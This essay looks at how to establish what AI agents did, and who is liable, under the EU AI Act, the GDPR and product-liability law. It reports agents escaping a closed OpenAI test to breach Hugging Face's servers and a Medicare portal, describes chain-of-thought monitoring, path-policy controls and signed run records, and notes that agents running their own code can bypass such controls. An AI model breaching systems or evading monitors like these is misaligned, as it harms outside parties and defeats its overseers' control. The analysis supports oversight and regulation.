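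The table also includes only incidents that somebody discovered. If a breach comes to light after eight months and the logs are gone, investigators may not be able to identify the agent. The comparison therefore makes keeping logs for six months look more adequate than it is.

The Hugging Face attack might have taken much longer to trace if its victim had not noticed it. The government's systems failed to detect the Medicare breach, and OpenAI did not find it for almost eight weeks.

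By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, planned its monitoring of 122 runs beforehand. Planning lets observers decide what to record and where to keep it out of the agent's reach. They also know how many runs there are, which METR's investigators had to estimate from messages and transcripts. But with only 122 runs, a behaviour that appeared in none of them could still occur in up to 2.4% of similar runs, by the same 95% standard as before.

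OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But the company made this estimate knowing what the attack looked like, and the monitoring might work less well against an unfamiliar one. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers.

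### Which law covers an accident during testing?

The AI Act applies only partly to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The agents' escape to Hugging Face's servers hardly fits this definition, because OpenAI had planned a test in a closed environment.

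The exclusion therefore probably covers the internal research model behind most of the attack, even though the exclusion makes most sense if an untested model cannot harm anyone outside the laboratory.

METR's investigators, by contrast, describe GPT-5.6 Sol as publicly deployed. If it was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI was no longer testing it "prior to" its release. OpenAI might argue that it was testing a separate version with some safeguards switched off.

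The rules for general-purpose models may reach further. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, applies incident reporting throughout a model's life. It gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, that deadline would have been 25 July, counting from 20 July. In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified the Australian government 30 days after discovering the breach, although that breach may not have been serious enough to fall under the code.

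| Incident | Does Article 2(8) exclude it? | Could the rules for general-purpose models apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, internal research model | Probably | Unclear, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model |
| Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably not, if the model was already on the EU market | Yes, but a duty to report requires a serious incident |
| Medicare portal | Depends on the model and whether it was already on the EU market | Possibly, through a model that OpenAI sells in the EU |
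| Anthropic's three breaches | Depends on the same question for each model | Possibly, for the models on the EU market |

Other laws apply whether or not a model is on sale. Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement concerns unauthorised access to computers, and Australia can apply its own law to the Medicare breach. But such offences usually require intent by a person. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record, though an offence may require only that somebody meant to gain access. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents centres on death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to get around controls, so it is uncertain whether any of these breaches qualifies.

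By November 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack but before METR and OpenAI published their reports. Article 91 lets it formally request documents and other information from a provider, which could include the transcripts or an explanation of the 96 altered ones. A formal request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

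If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Such an evaluation could show how readily a model leaves its assigned task, but the July transcripts would still be needed as evidence of what the agents did at Hugging Face. It is doubtful whether Article 92 covers a research model that OpenAI never put on the market.

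### When a provider must report a serious incident

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems on the EU market, so none of the breaches in the table appears to fall under it. It will matter more for the recruitment agent, though it won't take practical effect for recruitment systems until December 2027.

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm:

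- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters because many AI systems cause harm only through a person's decision. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an AI system's misreading of a medical image. Likewise, if the sick-leave note lowered an applicant's ranking and the recruiter let the rejection go out, her involvement alone would not break the causal link.

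The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

Reporting requires much less evidence than a determination does. Suppose a complaint leads the software firm to a summary, written shortly after the agent opened the applicant's file, that calls her "often unavailable". The firm could not yet prove that the phrase came from the sick-leave note or that it changed the ranking. But both would be reasonably likely, so the firm should not wait for proof before reporting.

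After reporting, the firm has to investigate. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. It would be safer for a firm that discovered the leak to switch the agent off, save its memory, settings and logs, and notify the authority before changing anything, even though it would naturally want to erase the memory and install a corrected version immediately.

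## What can regulators do about facts they cannot verify?

A provider can report a likely leak without proof, but a court may still have to decide whether the sick-leave note reached the second agent and who should pay if it did. Lawmakers have three ways to deal with cases where the log does not show what happened. They can require better records of future runs. They can decide in advance which party loses when a fact stays unknown, which settles the dispute without establishing the fact. Or they can restrict what agents may do and give public bodies the means to check developers' claims.

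### Rules that take the whole path into account

The control program that Kaptein and colleagues propose, which could enforce the bank's rule about access to the deal room, relies on path policies. A path policy is a function that the program evaluates before each action:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*′, Σ) → [0, 1]

The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. It depends on four inputs:

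- *A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and its owner.
- *P* is the path so far.
- *s*′ is the action the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is the state of the organisation, such as which agents have opened which data.

Ordinary access control usually depends only on the agent and the type of action. It can forbid all emails, but it cannot forbid only the emails an agent sends after opening a certain file.

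One policy is meant to stop data from leaving the organisation. Every tool call receives a sensitivity level, and the program records the highest level so far. If the next action would send anything outside the organisation, the score is that highest level divided by the maximum on the scale. Otherwise, the score is zero.

Suppose the employer rates CVs 4 and personnel records 9 on a scale of 0 to 10. On Friday, the agent opened the personnel database in step 3, so its request to the diploma service in step 5 would score 9/10 = 0.9. If it had checked the diplomas before opening the database, the same request would have scored 0.4. The employer sets the scores at which the program allows an action, pauses it for a person's approval or blocks it.

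The policy does not take the request's content into account, so the score of 0.9 does not show that health information left the company. The request contained names, dates of birth and diplomas. The score also does not yet mean a 90% probability of a violation, because that would require many past runs in which somebody had established whether one occurred. Kaptein and colleagues say such data do not exist on the necessary scale. Kyvvu, the company where two of the three researchers work, sells a program of this kind that uses the scores as indications of severity.

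The program also combines the scores of all its policies into one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of about 0.40, which might be enough to block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The combined score is the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Two policies that check for almost the same thing and each return 0.5 would produce a combined score of 0.75, although the second adds hardly any information.

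An auditor can verify whether the employer's control worked as intended. The same inputs always produce the same score, so an auditor with the recorded path, the proposed action and the organisation's state can recalculate the score and compare the program's decision with the employer's thresholds.

### A certificate for each run

*Proof of Execution*, the system of signed records that Rhodes and Kang propose, aims to show that a run stayed within its authorisation. That authorisation is a "contract", a machine-readable document that states on whose behalf the agent acts, what it may do, which policies apply and when the permission expires. A run then goes through these stages:

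1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A gateway compares the action with the contract and signs its decision to allow or refuse it.
3. If the gateway allows the action, a separate program carries it out. Only this program has the necessary credentials, and it must wait until a recorder has confirmed an entry for the action.
4. The recorder signs each entry and links it to the previous one, as in a tamper-evident log.
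5. A checker examines the complete record and issues a certificate if every test succeeds.

The checker tests whether a valid contract covered the run and whether the gateway allowed each action with an effect. It also checks that nothing happened after a refusal, that the entries are unaltered, and that the record matches the stored inputs, model version and settings that somebody could use to replay the run. A replay would repeat what happened with those inputs, so the bank could not use it to learn what its agents would have written without the bid.

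Rhodes and Kang, who work for the vendor AlphaBitCore, tested a prototype on a single computer with two kinds of attack, each in 10,000 trials. In one, a program changed data without asking the gateway. In the other, somebody altered, reordered or deleted entries. The checker rejected every attacked record and none of the untouched ones. The design guarantees both results as long as nobody steals a signing key, and the tests did not include stolen keys. Rhodes and Kang say that the figures confirm the mechanism but not its security.

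The prototype added only about 2.7 milliseconds to a run, and a typical record of eight events took up just 1.1 kilobytes, excluding the stored inputs.

| Determination | What path policies can show | What *Proof of Execution* can show |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The agent had opened sensitive data before it sent something outside | The agent contacted an outside service, and a stored copy of the request is genuine |
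| Could a human intervene? | An approval came before the action | Only what the employer made a condition in the contract |
| Did the information barrier hold? | The agent had opened data on one side before acting on the other | Which recorded event led to which, but not what a summary drew on |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | The action met the employer's rules on time and approval | A signed contract covered the action, and the revocation log contained no withdrawal |

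*Proof of Execution* is strongest on the last question. But its method would still have certified the rejections that went out after the head of personnel withdrew the mandate by phone, because nobody had yet recorded the withdrawal.

### What better records still miss

Both systems can monitor only actions that pass through them. An agent that can write and run its own code might contact a service directly, and Kaptein and colleagues recommend confining such agents to a closed environment. People can also bypass both systems. If the recruiter pasted the forty summaries into a chatbot on her phone, neither system would record it. Employers that rent an agent from another company may get only the agent's logs, which they can examine afterwards but cannot use to stop an action.

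An entry can also be false from the start. If someone at the employer mistakenly gave the personnel database a sensitivity of 2, the request in step 5 would score only 0.4, the score for the CVs alone, and might go through. The signed record would reliably show that the program had applied a sensitivity of 2, even though that number was wrong.

The hardest part may be turning the law into rules a program can apply. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a method for converting legal duties into checks at four points in an agent's work. In a simulated purchasing task, the method let through no violations of strict rules when the checks recognised violations perfectly. When the checks made errors, violations got through in line with the error rate. The paper warns that a badly written rule leaves a company with a system that is "auditable against the wrong specification".

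*Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026) proposes blocking an action, such as "reject employment applicant 812", until a protected program confirms that every condition has been met, including any required human check. The proposal is one inventor's unfinished draft, and it explicitly leaves to others whether the human check is legally sufficient.

Someone at the employer would therefore have had to decide before Friday whether "often unavailable" counts as health information. If each company decides for itself, an authority will later have to re-examine every decision. Lawmakers in two older fields avoided much of this work by prescribing the categories themselves.

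### Who was driving, and who made the trade?

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for cars that can keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. Each car must have a recorder, because police and insurers need to know after a crash whether the system or the driver was in control. The recorder logs about a dozen kinds of event, including when the system was switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, and when it detected a collision. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to one second and, where there is one, a reason, such as whether the driver ended automated driving with a button or by turning the wheel.

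Suppose the system asks the driver to take over at 14.02.10, she turns the wheel at 14.02.17 and the car hits a barrier at 14.02.19. The recorder shows that she had been in control for about two seconds when the car crashed. An investigator does not have to infer this from the car's movements, because the recorder logs "system on" and "system off", which are the categories needed to apply the law.

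The regulation also gives the driver time to intervene. If she does not respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. Together with the log, this rule lets an investigator establish that the driver had notice, a way to act and a known amount of time. The investigator still cannot tell whether two seconds were enough to avoid the barrier, or what the driver saw when she looked up.

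Similarly, Article 26 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation requires investment firms to report their transactions to the authorities by the end of the next working day. The report must identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and the one responsible for carrying it out. Each algorithm has its own identification code, which the firm must use consistently. The authority thus receives its own copy of the record before any dispute arises, which makes later tampering much harder.

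This rule would only partly help in the case of the bank's pump manufacturer. If a trader bought shares after reading "consider buying", the report would name the trader, because he made the decision. It would not mention agent B or show whether the bid had influenced B's message. A supervisor would need other evidence to establish why the trader decided to buy.

### Why open-ended tasks are harder

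A lane-keeping system does one job, so regulators could list in advance nearly everything an investigator would ask about. An agent told to "deal with my inbox" might pay a bill, cancel a holiday or forward a medical letter. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, a policy brief from the University of Pavia, argues that product regulation relies on three assumptions that fail for such agents:

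- The product has a defined purpose. "Helping users" is too broad to identify any risks, and a narrower purpose would misdescribe a general agent.
- Its foreseeable misuses are limited. People can misuse a coffee machine in only a few ways, but an agent can combine its tools in ways that its developer never considered.
- Somebody can estimate how likely and how serious the possible harms are. An agent changes both as it acts, for instance by sending an email.

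The categories also become less clear with agents. A car's system is either on or off, but a recruiter can share control with an agent by approving some steps, ignoring others and rewriting one email. An algorithm's identifying code is hard to assign to an agent whose memory changes every day, because it is unclear when the agent becomes a different algorithm.

However, the difficulty of foreseeing an agent's tasks is a weaker objection to prescribed records than to risk assessment, because a regulator can require an entry for certain kinds of action without foreseeing every task. Whatever the task, an agent can affect outsiders only in a limited number of ways, such as sending a message, making a payment, deleting data or handing work to another agent. For each of these, the law could require the entry to state the recipient, the content or its legal category, the authority relied on, and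 any notice given to a person. The AI Act already prescribes a list of what must be logged for remote biometric identification.

Such a list would make the questions about data, intervention and authority much easier to answer. It would help less with the information barrier, because no prescribed entry can show what information a model used to produce its answer. For that barrier, the law could only require a record of what each agent had opened before it wrote to another.

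### Who loses when nobody knows?

Courts must decide cases even when the evidence is poor, so they apply a burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact remains uncertain. In most civil cases the burden falls on the person making the claim. A rejected job applicant may be unable to meet it, because the employer and the software firm have all the records.

Article 5(2) of the GDPR, by contrast, requires the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to be "able to demonstrate" that it follows the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness and security. If the applicant complains that the agent sent her details to the diploma service, the employer has to show that it had a legal basis and protected the data properly, even if she has not proved otherwise.

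In 2019, hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on millions of people. One of those people sued, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the agency had to prove that its security measures had been appropriate. The break-in alone did not prove that they were inadequate. The person suing still had to prove that she had suffered damage, but a well-founded fear that her data would be misused could count as damage.

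The duty to demonstrate compliance therefore helps regulators most in judging whether an organisation's precautions were adequate. It does not establish that protected data left the company on Friday, and to fine the employer, an authority must still establish an infringement that was at least negligent.

Discrimination law shifts the burden in another way. If the sick leave was related to a disability and the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. In 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whom the company had hired instead, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything at all could count as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. An employer that could not explain its agent's ranking might face a similar inference.

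Any such rule produces errors, and lawmakers can only choose which kind. Suppose 100 applicants complain of a leak, 20 of them are right, and the logs cannot show which ones. Other evidence, such as a suspicious phrase in an email, points to a leak in 15 of the 20 real cases and in 12 of the other 80.

| Rule | Real leaks for which the company is liable | Companies wrongly held liable |
|---|---|---|
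| The applicant must prove the leak with near certainty | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| The company must disprove the leak | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 |
| The court presumes a leak if the other evidence makes one likely | 15 of 20 | 12 of 80 |

The third rule looks like a sensible compromise, though even under it 12 of the 27 findings against a company would be wrong. The rules also affect what companies record. Companies have a strong reason to keep a better log under the second rule, because it could clear them in 80 cases, whereas under the first rule a better log can only hurt them.

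### Suing the maker of an agent

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, comes close to the third rule. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but the directive helps in several ways:

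- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
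- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. A recital gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

Suppose a woman buys an agent to tidy her online storage, and it deletes her family photos. The directive covers her loss because it includes the destruction of data that people do not use for work. If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the agent's log, the court will presume a defect. But the manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has. If the log contains just "11.31, storage tool, delete, permitted", the manufacturer can disclose all of it without revealing whether she asked for the deletion.

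The directive partly closes this gap. According to another recital, a product can also break mandatory safety rules if it lacks a means of logging that the law requires. That could matter for a high-risk system once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, but an agent that tidies photos is not high-risk, so the logging requirement would not cover it. She would have to rely on the rule for technically complex cases and show that a defect was likely.

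The directive would not help most of the twenty-six applicants. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data. Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone does not create liability under it. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on an AI provider's or user's fault, but abandoned it in 2025. The applicants are left with the GDPR, discrimination law and national rules.

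### When courts trusted the Post Office's computer

A presumption can also protect the party that controls the records. From 1999, the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the person in charge of the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data, most of them in private prosecutions by the Post Office.

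Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament abolished that rule because it seemed impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it had not. The people who ran Post Office branches could hardly produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the reports of known faults.

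In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the branch knowing. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had treated Horizon's figures as proof of a loss and left defendants to show that there had been none. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute.

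The recruiter could face the same problem with an agent's log. It might record that she approved the rejections at 11.52, when an assistant agent had cleared the notice through her account. If a court presumed the log was right, she would have to disprove the entry without access to the software firm's fault reports.

It therefore matters whom a presumption favours. Counting missing or doubtful records against the company that designed the log encourages better logs, but nobody is encouraged to look for faults if the log is presumed correct against someone who cannot inspect it. Before relying on an agent's log against an individual, a company should at least have to disclose the known faults, who could write or change entries, and whether agents could use the person's account.

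### Keeping agents within limits

Regulators could also avoid some of these disputes by restricting agents. Faroldi sees two complementary options. Regulators can limit agents to settings narrow enough for product-style risk assessment, and they can develop rules that treat general agents more like people who can follow the law.

For the first option, he suggests measuring how far an agent falls short of ideal behaviour in its setting, or adding the probabilities that it will break each of a set of rules. If the recruitment agent leaked health information in 0.1% of runs and wrote to the wrong person in 1%, the sum would be 0.011 violations per run, or 22 in 2,000 runs. Only two of those would be leaks, so a regulator would probably want to give more serious violations greater weight.

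These measures have the same weakness as other statistics about many runs. The restriction itself helps more with the four determinations. If the law forbade recruitment agents to open health records, and the gateway enforced the ban, an investigator could rule out this kind of leak from the personnel database in every run. A law could also require a longer delay before actions that are hard to reverse. If rejections had to wait until the next working day, the recruiter would have time to read all twenty-six, and the head of personnel's phone call would probably be entered in the register before the emails went out.

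Restrictions can push people towards tools that leave less evidence. A recruiter who finds the approved agent too limited may paste the CVs into a general chatbot, and her employer may never find out. Because this kind of switch is hard to detect, a ban on certain uses is also hard to enforce.

Faroldi's second option is much more speculative. He argues that sufficiently general agents can respond to reasons if developers design them properly, so regulators should study whether legal duties could apply to the agents directly. The brief draws on a proposal called Law-Following AI, in which developers would train agents to treat legal rules as reasons for action and not just as something to weigh against a gain.

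Even if this worked, it would not make any of the four determinations easier to verify. Faroldi himself says that observers cannot reliably distinguish an agent that accepts a rule from one that merely complies with it. A law-abiding agent would probably leak less often, but after a complaint an investigator would still need to know what it did on Friday. It is also unclear what it would mean to hold an agent accountable when it has no money to pay damages. The brief suggests examining compulsory insurance and making developers liable as a fallback, which would return the question of proof to the company.

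### Giving public bodies the means to check

In November 2026, several civil society groups wrote an open letter to the EU's heads of state and government, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the groups argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties for advanced models rest on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, for example about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market.

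Those requests show how much the Commission depends on the companies. Among other things, it asked how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

A public laboratory could check some claims by repeating a developer's tests. Suppose a developer reports that its agent exceeded its task in two of 1,000 test runs, and the laboratory finds 11 in another 1,000. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so the laboratory would have good reason to question the developer's figure. Records of computing power might also reveal large numbers of runs that a developer had not mentioned. Neither check would establish what an agent did in a particular run.

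To check such facts, a public body needs the power to have records preserved at once and enough experts to read them. METR's investigators relied on transcripts that OpenAI selected and had no right to search its systems. An authority could demand the transcripts that METR did not receive. 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by Politico, says that the AI Office has engaged independent researchers, including some from METR, to help with its supervision. METR's presence in both roles suggests that few people can do this work, and regulators will have to watch for conflicts of interest when an organisation that helps them also works with the companies.

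Unreleased models are a particular problem, since an internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) argues that the most capable models are often unreleased and that Canada and the EU should jointly demand to see more of them. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

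Most of companies' international commitments so far are voluntary. In the Paris call for AI safety and security, ten developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to allow some independent testing and give early warning of problems. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, and that it was unclear how anybody would enforce the commitments.

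### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

Storage is the smallest cost. At 10,000 runs a day, the signed records in *Proof of Execution* would take up about 330 megabytes a month. Rhodes and Kang estimate that the stored inputs could add ten to a hundred times as much, which would still fit on an ordinary memory stick. Labelling data, writing rules and investigating blocked actions take staff time, which is a greater burden for a small employer than for a bank. A failure of the control program is also expensive, because Kaptein and colleagues say that where the law requires the program's guarantees, the agents must stop until it works again. These costs make it reasonable to limit the strictest duties to actions that could cause serious harm.

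Companies also object that detailed records reveal trade secrets, and security researchers worry that storing the records centrally would attract attackers. These are real concerns, but courts already handle confidential evidence, and the Product Liability Directive requires them to protect trade secrets when they order disclosure. A company could leave its logs with an independent custodian that releases individual runs only when an authority orders it. Kaptein and colleagues suggest separating the record of the control program's decisions, which auditors could see routinely, from the content of each step, which only an investigator could open.

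The objection from workers and users is harder to answer. The records that could prove the recruiter had a chance to intervene would also show how fast she works and how often she leaves her desk. In Germany, the works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but it does not say that employers may use the system's oversight records only to investigate the agent.

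People who use agents at home would reveal even more, because the log of an agent that manages someone's inbox contains messages from friends, doctors and banks who never agreed to the disclosure. It would be better to keep the content of these logs on the user's own device and let her decide whether to disclose it in a dispute. But an authority could not then look for leaks that no user had noticed.
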